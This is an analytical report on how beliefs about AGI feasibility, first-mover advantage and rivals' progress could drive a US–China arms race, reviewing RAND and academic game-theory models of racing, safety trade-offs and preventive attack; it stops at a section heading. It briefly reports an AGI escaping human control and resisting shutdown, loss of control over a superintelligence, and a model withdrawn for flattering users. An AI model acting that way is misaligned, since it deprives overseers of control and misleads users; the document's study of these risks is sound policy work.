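# Perceived and Actual AI Feasibility, First-Mover Advantage and Arms-Race Dynamics

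## What is claimed about beliefs and arms races

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people at most of the tasks that matter to an economy or an army. Companies in the United States and China are racing to build it, and both governments have made leadership in AI a strategic aim. Experts disagree about how near AGI is, how far ahead the leading country is and how much the winner would gain, so governments have to make decisions based on their best guesses. A growing literature in international security argues that these guesses could lead to an arms race or even a war, whether or not they are right.

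On 25 March 2025, Jim Mitre told a US Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity that nations' perceptions of AGI's feasibility, and of the advantage it might give to whoever gets it first, "could become as critical as the technology itself" (Mitre, 2025). Mitre runs the Global and Emerging Risks division of RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. He drew the testimony, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, from a paper of the same name that he and his colleague Joel Predd had published that February.

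Mitre and Predd named five problems. AGI might produce a "wonder weapon", for example a first cyberattack so complete that the victim cannot retaliate. It might shift the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it at scale. It might teach non-experts to make dangerous weapons, including virulent malware. It might escape human control and act as an independent agent, perhaps resisting attempts to switch it off. The pursuit of AGI might itself make the world less stable.

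Instability is the only problem on the list that could arise without AGI. Mitre argued that the race for dominance among nations and companies raises tension, as the nuclear arms race did, and that seeking superiority may provoke the conflict it was meant to deter. How much risk a government will accept before it acts depends both on what its rivals can do and on what it thinks they can and intend to do. A government that misjudges its rivals could therefore start an arms build-up or act pre-emptively, as people feared during the Cold War.

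Mitre said only that perceptions could matter as much as the technology. Others go further. In a volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller holds that, for deterrence and stability, the real rate of progress towards AGI matters less than what decision-makers believe about it. Mueller's claim, unlike Mitre's, would fail if capabilities also turned out to matter a great deal. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn of an all-out race driven by the expectation that the winner will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, goes furthest. He writes in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, that conflict over AI probably depends mainly on whether national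 leaders are "AGI-pilled", meaning that they think the technology is as momentous as its builders do.

### The terms

Authors define AGI differently, so a leader can easily believe in one kind but not another. Mitre defines it as human-level or superhuman intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Mueller adds a capacity for autonomous self-improvement, the basis for forecasts of explosive growth, and does not expect such a system before the 2030s. Sarah Kreps defines it as a system that reasons, learns and plans by itself across many domains, and expects it in 15 to 30 years. Miles Brundage considers the term too vague to rely on, but predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Mueller, Kreps and Brundage all wrote for the same volume by Kreps and colleagues, so a leader who read it in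 2025 could have taken away a date as early as 2027 or as late as 2055.

An arms race is a build-up in which each rival expands its capabilities because the other does. In an AGI race, states mainly build up chips, data centres and skilled people, but a state can also move faster by giving less weight to reducing risk. First-mover advantage is what the first state to obtain a technology gains over the second. Its size and duration can vary independently, so a huge advantage might last only six months while a modest one is permanent.

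Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German trade and colonies, whatever Britain intended. Jervis also included beliefs in the theory, writing that decision-makers "act in terms of the vulnerability they feel", which can differ from their actual vulnerability.

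Mueller deliberately defines a preventive attack loosely, as the use of armed force or similar means, such as cyberattack, to weaken a rival before a possible conflict. Bombing a data centre, secretly corrupting a model and assassinating researchers would all count. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker strikes first because it believes its rival is about to attack. International law may permit pre-emptive attacks, but it usually forbids preventive ones. Mitre's testimony refers to pre-emption, whereas Mueller thinks preventive attack is the route to war most relevant to an AGI race.

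### Four beliefs and what each could lead to

"Beliefs about AGI" covers at least four separate judgements: whether and when AGI can be built, how far along the rival is, how much being first is worth and how long that advantage lasts, and how dangerous it is to rush. A government can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

A government that thinks AGI is impossible, or forty years off, has little reason to race for it or to sabotage others' work on it. Once it decides that AGI is possible and near, it commits money and talent and comes under time pressure, which tends to reduce testing because testing delays release. It may also hide its work to avoid alerting a rival that has not yet reached the same conclusion. Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the long stretch before AGI arrives, when states suspect that something is coming but cannot tell who has what. She favors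 faster development, provided that the main players can observe one another's progress, whereas Brundage thinks the speed is itself the danger.

Beliefs about a rival's progress are hard to check. Outsiders can count missiles, but AI progress, as Kreps points out, is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. A state that thinks its rival is level with it or slightly ahead has reason to hurry, but one that thinks it is far behind may prefer to be a "fast follower" that copies or steals what the leader develops, or may try to slow the leader down by sabotage. Each side has reason to conceal its progress, which encourages the other to assume the worst.

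The same judgement includes the rival's intentions, and officials can make assumptions about these without noticing. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases, in which Britain built alone, Russia built alone, or both built, and favoured building the railway. He never considered the case in which neither built, an omission that Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. An analysis of whether to build data centres could easily omit the same case.

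The value of being first is, to my reading of the argument's structure,

 the belief on which most of the danger hangs. Mueller lists four things that enthusiasts expect AGI to give its owner: offensive military and cyber power that nobody can withstand, defences that hold even against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating other countries' politics. A leader who expects all four, permanently, is looking at the survival of the state. But Mitre's own testimony contains a reason for doubt, since he notes that in the history of military innovation adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. James Fearon, also writing in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power, nor a perfect defence against one. A leader whom Fearon persuades can lose the race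 and still sleep.

States would consider attacking mainly at the top of that range. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, developed a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive war. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, rates the risk highest where leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages, rapid change and a durable lead, but still considers war improbable in absolute terms. Sabotage requires less conviction than war. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, assess a proposal called "mutually assured AI malfunction", under which rivals would respond to any state's bid for sole dominance with preventive sabotage.

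RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models the choice to accelerate as a balance between the perceived benefits of being first and the perceived risks. Leaders who think the risks are small will see safety work as mere delay. Brundage believes that commercial competition already leads AI companies to rush. In 2025, companies reported giving outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. He concedes that better-established safety procedures explain part of the change. Fear of AGI can also lead to haste. A government that takes the danger seriously may conclude that a careless rival must not get there first, which gives it a motive to hurry or to sabotage that a more relaxed government lacks.

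An attacker has to believe that AGI is coming, that its rival will get it, and that the consequences will be dire and lasting. It also has to believe that force would work and bring only harm it could bear, which is a judgement about missiles, air defences and retaliation as much as about AI.

### Being wrong in either direction

For feasibility alone, belief and fact can combine in four ways.

| | Leaders believed it feasible | Leaders did not believe it feasible, or not in time |
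|---|---|---|
| **It was feasible** | The American atomic bomb | A German atomic bomb in the Second World War |
| **It was not feasible** | Edward Teller's first design for a hydrogen bomb | No clear instance |

*Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the wartime and Cold War races, gives three reasons why Germany decided against a nuclear sprint, and only the first is purely a belief about timing. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The second reason was an actual shortage of raw materials and manpower. The third was that Werner Heisenberg, the programme's leading scientist, could not rule out that fission would ignite the atmosphere.

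Teller's first hydrogen bomb design did not work, but a different one later did, so a verdict of "not feasible" applies to a particular design at a particular date. The cell for weapons that nobody could build and nobody tried to build is empty because such weapons leave few records. As a result, the historical record over-represents races.

The table also leaves out mistaken beliefs about the rival. American and British scientists were right that an atomic bomb was possible but wrong that Germany was racing them to build one. The "missile gap" of the late 1950s was a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had, and nobody doubted that missiles were feasible.

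A false alarm costs money and can create the threat it warned of, because a rival that sees the build-up but not the mistake behind it builds in response and so appears to confirm the alarm. A missed development leaves a country unprepared. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) cite the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine as cases in which American policymakers could foresee many of the underlying trends but failed to plan for the worst of them. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, say that assuming AGI away would risk leaving the United States "intellectually bankrupt the moment AGI arrives". In a video that RAND published with the testimony, Mitre asked for plans covering a technological surprise in which China gets ahead.

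Trying to prevent one error can make the other more likely. Clark calls this a trap for people who work on AI policy. If they persuade leaders that AGI will change the world, they may also persuade them that a rival's project is worth attacking, but keeping leaders uninformed seems indefensible. As a partial solution, Frelinger and Mueller suggest spending on measures that would help whichever belief proves right, such as making the AI industry harder to cripple. This would let a country prepare without racing, but Mueller's chapter concedes that most of the cost of such defences comes at the start and that some of them could slow the country's own AI work.

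### What would count as evidence

In one sense the claim is trivially true, because every government acts on what it believes. It becomes testable only if beliefs differ from the facts by enough, and for long enough, to change what governments do. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis, gives a decent argument that they will not. It reasons that China has excellent spies and American AI projects have weak security, so Beijing's beliefs about American progress should stay close to the truth. But it also says that more of China's influential figures than of America's seem to doubt that large language models will scale to superintelligence. Good espionage cannot settle that question, because it can reveal what an American laboratory has built but not what the next model will do.

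The most useful cases are therefore those in which belief and fact diverged. Explanations based on belief and on fact predict the same conduct when a government correctly believes that a weapon is feasible and builds it, but different conduct when it races against a programme that does not exist or neglects one that would have worked. If policy changes after new intelligence alters a government's estimate of a rival's programme, but the programme itself has not changed, belief is the likelier cause. If the government learns that the threat was imaginary and continues anyway, something else is driving the policy, perhaps budgets or prestige.

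Disagreement among people with the same facts is weaker evidence, but it is common. Jervis describes how Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of the programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. The disagreement shows that beliefs shaped the advice but not that they shaped the decision, and some participants may have adopted the estimate that suited the policy they already wanted.

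For that reason, private papers written before a decision are better evidence than speeches. Vladimir Putin said that the winner of the race for AI superiority "will become the ruler of the world" (quoted in World Economic Forum, 2018), but his remark does not show whether Russia spent money accordingly. The claim would be seriously weakened if states with the same beliefs behaved differently according to their means, or if states with similar means behaved alike whatever their leaders believed. Germany's shortage of materials and manpower is a small piece of such evidence.

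## Game-theory models of the decision to race

A game-theory model can help work out which beliefs would make racing the sensible choice for a government, but it is not evidence of what any government believes. In the simplest model, confidence that AGI can be built does not affect the decision to race, whereas one government's mistake about the size of the prize can lead two governments to race.

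### The RAND model

Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon published that model at RAND in 2025. Two countries each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less weight to reducing risk. Exactly one of them then builds AGI. The winner receives A, its gains from developing and adopting the technology. The loser receives B, its gains from adopting the technology after the winner has built it. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country still wins with probability x, less than one half. If either accelerates, both also lose c when AGI arrives, where c represents the harm from loss of control, misuse or conflict between great powers.

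Suppose first that the rival keeps to the baseline pace. A country that accelerates then raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Winning is worth A − B more than losing, so accelerating adds (0.5 − x)(A − B) to the country's expected payoff and subtracts c.

If the rival accelerates, a country that holds back wins with probability x, and accelerating too restores its chance to 0.5. The gain is again (0.5 − x)(A − B), but accelerating adds no further danger, because the rival's acceleration has already exposed both countries to it.

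So a country always does better by accelerating if its rival is accelerating. If its rival is restrained, it does better by accelerating only if the gain from haste exceeds c. When the gain does exceed c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries accelerate and take on the danger, but each has the same even chance of winning as before. If c is larger than the gain, the countries are in a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are then both stable, since neither country gains by changing course alone, but mutual restraint is better for both.

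RAND does not assign numerical values to the quantities. The payoffs below are this report's own calculations, in arbitrary units, with x = 0.3 and c = 8 throughout.

| What one state can expect if | A = 100, B = 40 | A = 85, B = 55 |
|---|---|---|
| both keep to the baseline pace | 70 | 70 |
| it alone accelerates | 74 | 68 |
| its rival alone accelerates | 50 | 56 |
| both accelerate | 62 | 62 |

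With the larger first-mover advantage, haste gains 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than 8, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the smaller advantage, haste gains 0.2 × 30 = 6, which is less than 8, so restraint is stable. The total value of AGI is the same in both columns (A + B = 140), and only its division between winner and loser differs. A leader who thinks AGI is the most valuable invention in history could therefore still have no reason to race for it, if the loser does nearly as well as the winner.

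Because x is above zero, the formula also implies that the gain from haste is always less than half of A − B, the value of being first. A leader who thinks the harm from haste is at least half that value is therefore never in a prisoner's dilemma, but may still race for fear that the rival will.

### One mistaken government

RAND assumes that both countries have the same information and perceptions, and lists this as a limitation of its model. This is the first assumption to drop in a theory about misperception.

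Suppose the right-hand column of the table is true, but one government wrongly believes the left-hand column. It accelerates because it expects to do better that way whether its rival holds back (74 against 70) or accelerates (62 against 50). The rival has the correct figures and would have been content with restraint, but if it foresees the first government's acceleration, it accelerates too, because that yields 62 rather than 56. Both end with 62 when they could have had 70. The mistaken government then sees its rival accelerate, as it expected from its mistaken figures, so it has no reason to look for the error.

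A government can have reason to accelerate without being sure that its rival will. In the right-hand column, restraint earns 2 more than acceleration if the rival holds back and 6 less if it does not, so the two choices are equal when the rival has a one-in-four chance of accelerating. In general, they are equal when that chance is 1 − g/c, where g is the gain from haste and c is the shared danger. If c were 60 instead of 8, a government would do better by holding back as long as the chance of its rival racing was below 90 per cent. A greater shared danger therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, provided there is some chance that the rival will also hold back.

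A government can also make the opposite mistake and underrate the prize. If the left-hand column is true but one government believes the right-hand one, it may hold back because it expects its rival to do the same. The correctly informed rival accelerates and gets 74, while the government that held back gets 50. Overrating the prize lowered each side's payoff by 8, whereas underrating it lowers one side's payoff by 20 and raises the other's by 4. A government that cares mainly about its own position therefore has a reason to err towards the larger estimate, and so does its rival.

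### Believing that AGI is possible, or near

In the RAND model, AGI is certain to arrive. If leaders instead give it a probability f, then f multiplies both the prize and the danger, since both depend on AGI arriving, and it cancels out. A government that thinks AGI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving therefore makes the same choice as one that thinks it has a 95 per cent chance.

That is plainly wrong as a description of governments, because racing also uses money, electricity, and engineers who could have done other work, whether or not AGI arrives. This report adds that cost to the model as k, and the arithmetic is again its own. Acceleration is now worthwhile against a restrained rival if f(g − c) exceeds k, and against an accelerating one if fg does. With k set to 1, a government in the left-hand column that puts the chance of AGI below about 8 per cent does not accelerate even if its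 rival does. Between 8 and 25 per cent it accelerates only if its rival does, and above 25 per cent it accelerates whatever its rival does. In the right-hand column a government never accelerates first, however confident it is in AGI, though above 17 per cent it will follow a rival that does.

A government therefore enters the race only if its belief in feasibility exceeds a threshold. Once it has entered, its behavior depends on how it views the prize and the danger. If commercial revenue covers most of the cost of the build-up, k is small and the threshold is low.

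Timing enters through RAND's second version of the model, in which the countries play round after round until AGI arrives. In each round there is a probability p that it does not, and the countries then collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI: C each if both keep to the baseline pace, F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

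(1 − p)/p × (g − c) < C − F.

The fraction on the left is the odds that AGI arrives in the current round. When leaders think AGI is far off, the odds are close to zero and interim profits determine the choice. As they come to think it is near, the odds rise and g − c carries more weight. In the left-hand column, g − c is 4. If leaders put the chance of arrival in a round at 10 per cent, restraint holds as long as its interim return exceeds that of lone acceleration by 0.44, but at 50 per cent it has to exceed it by 4. In the right-hand column, g − c is −2, so a higher chance of arrival makes restraint easier to sustain. At 10 per cent, restraint fails once lone acceleration earns 0.22 more per round, whereas at 50 per cent it holds until the difference reaches 2.

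This qualifies Clark's worry about leaders who become "AGI-pilled". Believing that AGI is close pushes a government towards racing if it thinks the prize outweighs the danger, and towards restraint if it thinks the opposite. The effect of an AGI briefing on a leader therefore depends on how much of it covers the danger.

RAND also considers countries that can punish each other. Both keep to the baseline pace, but if either accelerates, both do so permanently. If interim returns are set to zero for simplicity, restraint holds whenever c exceeds (1 − p)g. In the left-hand column, where both countries would accelerate if the game were played only once, restraint can last as long as AGI has less than a two-thirds chance of arriving in the coming round. A country that breaks the restraint gets a head start for only one round, but exposes itself to the danger whenever AGI arrives.

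Much then depends on the length of a "round", which in practice is the time a rival takes to notice the acceleration and respond. The two-thirds condition is easy to meet if that takes a month, but it may not be if a country can hide an accelerated programme for three years. A known end date also weakens restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Two governments that were both certain of the year AGI would arrive would therefore find it harder to restrain each other than two that had no idea.

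Oddly, the chance of AGI arriving in a given round of this version is the same whatever pace the countries choose, so accelerating affects who wins but not when. RAND suggests letting that chance grow as knowledge accumulates. This would improve the model, but it would not be enough to make AGI arrive sooner when countries race.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, reached a similar conclusion about timing with a different method. They simulated a population of 100 developers who copy whatever strategy is earning most. Some always take safety precautions, some never do, and some begin safely and then copy what the other side did last. Unsafe developers work one and a half times as fast but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. When the final prize was close and much larger than the profits along the way, the unsafe strategy took over unless the chance of a setback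 was above roughly 78 per cent, even though developers would have been better off collectively with safe methods from 33 per cent upwards. When the prize was remote, the safe strategies generally did better. The result also held when a setback hit everyone in the race. The assumption that developers imitate each other is reasonable for an industry but fits two governments planning ahead poorly, so the agreement with RAND is reassuring mainly because the methods differ so much.

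### When the rival is already racing

In the RAND model c disappears from the calculation once the rival accelerates. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds a whole theory on that disappearance. His players are deciding when to deploy an AGI that they could deploy now. It costs I to deploy and is worth V if it stays under control, which happens with probability π. If it does not, both sides suffer a loss D. The side that deploys first, the leader, keeps most of the value, and a share S goes to the follower. Their expected payoffs are

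leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The term for ruin is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them, and leading beats following when V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π). This threshold does not depend on the size of the catastrophe, D, but the value of V at which deployment breaks even, (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), does. Tan calls the values of V between the two the "suicide region", where a rational player deploys an AGI even though it expects to end up worse off than if nobody had deployed one.

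In the author's own example, I = 1, π = 0.8, D = 20 and S = 0, so the winner takes everything. A player prefers leading to following once V reaches 1.25, but deployment breaks even only at 6.25. At V = 3, the leader expects to lose 2.6 and the follower 4. If the catastrophe is twice as large, the expected losses rise to 6.6 and 8. Leading is still better by 1.4, but the break-even value rises to 11.25, so the suicide region grows.

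Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, both sides survive if neither strikes, so each has a reason to wait, and a more destructive war makes striking less attractive. In his model of an AGI race, waiting does not protect a side, because its rival's failure would ruin it too.

Tan's result depends heavily on what a player thinks will happen if it waits. He compares deploying now with watching the rival deploy now, and leaves out the possibility that both wait while safety research improves the odds for everyone. He acknowledges this, writing that RAND models the choice before the race begins, whereas he takes the rival's acceleration as the default. The two results are therefore compatible. The scale of the danger is irrelevant to a government that is certain its rival will deploy anyway, but if the government sees even a modest chance that the rival would return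 its restraint, a large enough danger still counts in favour of holding back.

The cancellation also requires that a second reckless competitor add nothing to the danger created by the first. RAND lists this among the assumptions that further work might change. Suppose, in the right-hand column of the earlier table, that the danger lowers a country's payoff by 8 if one country accelerates and by 15 if both do. A country that accelerated in response to a rival would then gain 6 but lose 7 from the added danger, so it would do better to hold back even if the rival were certain to race.

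Tan predicts that warning shots, meaning accidents large enough to frighten people but small enough to survive, will do little by themselves to slow the race, because they raise estimates of D, which cancels. But π, the chance of keeping control, does not cancel. In the example, reducing π from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the value at which a player prefers to lead from 1.25 to 5, because a player who loses control of an AGI also loses the prize. In this model, an accident would therefore delay deployment if leaders learned from it that a disaster was more likely than they had thought, but not if they learned only that one would be worse.

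Beliefs about relative competence do more damage than either. A player that thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's has an additional reason to go first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. The premium equals D multiplied by the perceived difference in the chance of keeping control. In the example, a difference of five percentage points, 0.80 against 0.75, makes the premium 1, which covers the entire cost of deployment. That player would deploy an AGI with no economic value to stop the other side from deploying one. The premium also grows with D, so the people most frightened of catastrophe have the strongest motive to hurry. Both sides can believe they are the safer one, though at least one of them must be wrong. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who all run companies in the race.

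The suicide region shrinks if a penalty falls only on the side that deploys, because that penalty does not cancel out, though Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral equal to twice the cost of global ruin. Sharing the prize also shrinks the region, and with the numbers above, guaranteeing the follower 44 per cent of the value eliminates it. As in the RAND model, the belief that the loser gets nothing makes the situation so bad. Tan offers the least support for this belief, which he takes from the literature on superintelligence, setting S at about zero.

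In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the United States and China as players that can also sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation yields the highest economic growth, but in a single play the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. He then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, each of which intensifies competition and reduces stability.

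Root's finding on repetition differs from RAND's, in which repeated play lets threats of retaliation support restraint. The two findings can both hold, because repetition helps when the most a cheat can gain is a one-round head start, but may not help when a cheat can use a round to cripple its opponent. In a final version, Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control and proliferation, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of AGI. Here he is closer to RAND than to Tan, in finding that a danger both sides recognise can change what they do.

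### Whether the case for racing defeats itself

Another criticism of racing accepts the racers' beliefs and examines what else follows from them. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the proposal that the United States should launch a Manhattan Project-scale effort to build artificial superintelligence, a system vastly better than people at almost every cognitive task. They argue that the case for such a project requires assuming that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, concerned with survival and aware of what is at stake.

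The first assumption requires a leap that is sudden and large enough to undermine a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up, or could see the advantage coming and interfere. But a rational, informed rival would see such a project as a threat to its existence and might attack it, perhaps in a limited way that it hoped would not bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways the project might avoid attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, which contradicts the second assumption. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or the rival might think it could win the race itself, in which case victory is far from assured.

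The same move produces two further dangers. First, if the state lost control of a system that could overpower a superpower's armed forces, the system would be a mortal threat to the state itself. Theorists expect control to be hardest during a sudden leap in capability, and the argument depends on such a leap. Second, if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have unprecedented power at home, which Katzke and Futerman think is incompatible with democratic checks.

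They conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint and race only if they expect others to. RAND calls this a coordination game. In RAND's terms, they argue that c rises with A − B, a connection that RAND leaves out. If the danger is a fixed fraction of the first-mover advantage, the size of the advantage cancels out, and the game depends only on whether that fraction exceeds 0.5 − x. With x = 0.3, restraint is stable if the danger exceeds a fifth of the advantage.

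Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against someone who holds both assumptions, as most public advocates of a superintelligence race do. It does not apply to a government that expects a useful but limited lead and wants to move quickly for ordinary commercial and military reasons. They acknowledge that the dominant American aim has been a general technological advantage over China, which they regard as a separate policy. The argument also shows that restraint is stable without showing how two suspicious governments would arrive at it. For that they rely on verification, which they are optimistic about because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think the opposite is true of AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are so intertwined that effective monitoring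 would expose each state's military and economic secrets.

### Knowing how far the rival has got

In RAND's model, the two countries know nothing about each other's progress, but this does not matter because they are identical. Real competitors differ, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) showed that better information about a rival can make a race more dangerous, although one would expect it to calm the competition.

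In their model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 minus the enmity between them. With no enmity, a team does not mind who wins, and with total enmity, it values a rival's success no more than a disaster. They compare three cases: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. They found that more teams, more enmity and, to their surprise, more information can all raise the danger.

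In a race between two teams that know each other's capabilities, the weaker team can overtake the stronger only by cutting its own safety. The leader has to choose a safety level low enough to make this not worthwhile for the weaker team. The highest such level is the gap in capability divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With total enmity, this is 80 per cent safety for a gap of 0.8 and 10 per cent for a gap of 0.1. Halving the enmity doubles the level, up to the same maximum.

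The author worked through the example for two teams with total enmity, whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.5. When neither team knows either capability, both choose 75 per cent safety, because each might be so far ahead that cutting safety further would gain it nothing. The risk of disaster is then 25 per cent. It rises to 50 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, because teams that know they are weak gamble on lower safety. When both capabilities are public, the risk averages 52 per cent, but it depends on the gap between the teams. Compared with neither team knowing anything, disclosure lowers the risk in the quarter of cases where the gap exceeds 0.75 and raises it in the rest.

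RAND objects that the framework leaves out the incentives behind each team's decision to invest. A more important limitation here is that the team with the highest score wins outright, however small its margin, which is true of few contests between states.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to field a powerful military technology that may cause a disaster for everyone. The states trade safety against performance under the same three conditions of information. The model also varies how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead in performance raises the chance of victory. The paper finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. Disclosure can weaken competition if states learn that they are far apart, or intensify it if they learn that they are close.

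Whether governments should reveal how advanced their AI is depends in part on the actual size of the lead, which researchers can partly measure. Disclosure helps when one government is clearly ahead and its rival cannot catch up in time, but does harm when the two are level and each had assumed otherwise. The leader therefore has a reason to disclose a large lead and hide a small one, and a rival that understands this will take silence as a sign that the lead is small.

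Two models from the Centre for the Governance of AI add detail about the laggard, the side that is behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is not very capable, or that faces only a moderately hostile rival, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* describes a bargain that can be self-enforcing, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But when the two sides see pre-eminence as very valuable, the bargain prevents a race only if the gap between them is the right size.

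Tan takes a compatible view of monitoring. If inspection shows that a rival is years from being able to deploy AGI, the leader can relax and attend to safety, even inside the suicide region. Near the end of the race, inspection is dangerous because a state that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush to deploy an unsafe system first. He recommends combining verification with a promise to share the prize, so that a state is less alarmed to learn it is behind.

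### A fast race in the open

These results bear directly on a dispute between Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Kreps wants a fast and open race, while Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Kreps argues that the ambiguous period before AGI could be dangerous, citing the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also expects AGI to help by forecasting how an adversary would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

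Kreps proposes combining openness with speed, and the two need to be tested separately. Her proposal would let governments and leading companies see benchmark results, the scale of training runs and similar signs. Most of these reveal a rival's position, the kind of information that raised the danger in three-quarters of the cases above. Information about a rival's conduct, meaning whether it is keeping to an agreed pace, is more helpful in the models, because RAND's threat of retaliation is useless without it. Kreps does mention tools that could supply this information, such as tracking computing power, auditing hardware and measuring energy use, and says that states could use them to signal restraint. But a racing state has no restraint to signal, so her openness would do more for an agreement to go slowly than for the fast race she recommends.

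Kreps has a better argument than the formal results suggest. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a team that knows nothing assumes that its rival is average. Kreps, following Jervis, thinks that governments without information assume the worst. If she is right, ignorance is much more dangerous than the model implies, and disclosure would often reassure governments. In the right-hand column of the table, a government that suspects a 60 per cent chance of acceleration will race, but it will not if it learns that the chance is really 10 per cent. Which view is right depends on how officials think, and mathematics cannot settle that.

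Whether to hurry through the ambiguous period depends on how long it would otherwise last. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of it carries a 2 per cent chance of war through miscalculation. The cumulative risk is 33 per cent over twenty years and 10 per cent over five, so shortening the period from twenty years to five would be worthwhile if it added less than about 23 percentage points of other risks. If Kreps's forecast of 15 to 30 years is right, hurrying could eliminate many years of ambiguity. Brundage's forecast, made in 2025 for the end of 2027, left about two years, with a 4 per cent risk of war, so even eliminating the period would have justified very little additional danger.

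Brundage's best evidence that competition erodes safety is that by 2025 the three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had all written into their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. This matches RAND's coordination game, in which each player holds back if the others do and accelerates if they do not. He also cites products released with known or easily discoverable faults, including a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. These faults were minor, and they show that competition can hurry a release, but not that it would lead a government to risk a catastrophe.

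He also argues that the strategic position in AI could change within weeks or months, whereas Cold War concepts such as mutually assured destruction had years to mature. That speed would matter a good deal in RAND's repeated game, where restraint lasts only if a country can detect cheating and react before AGI is likely to arrive. Fast progress leaves less time to do this and does not make detection any quicker.

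However, the models do not prove that speed is dangerous. RAND assumes that haste increases risk and says that strategies may change if this is false, so citing its model in support of Brundage only repeats that assumption. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, the leader can be both first and safe if it is far enough ahead. Brundage's position is strongest when two rivals are close and each thinks that a narrow win would be decisive.

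He does not object to openness itself. His own remedy is common safety standards, with inspectors who check compliance partly by tracking computing power. He and Kreps differ on whether openness could survive a fast race, and the volume's editors suggest that the answer may depend on whether competitive pressure makes transparency less likely. Kreps concedes that disclosure is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that opens up while its rival does not may put itself at a disadvantage. She also concedes that China might calculate that secrecy offers it an advantage. The closer and faster the race, the more the disadvantage of opening up alone would matter, and the more likely both sides would be to go back to guessing.

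## Theory of preventive attack on a rival's programme

In most models of racing, a government can either hurry or hold back. A government that expects to lose can also try to wreck its rival's programme. Political scientists worked out when such an attack would make sense well before anyone applied the question to AI, and their answer depends on how much power the rival is forecast to gain soon.

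### Bargaining and the commitment problem

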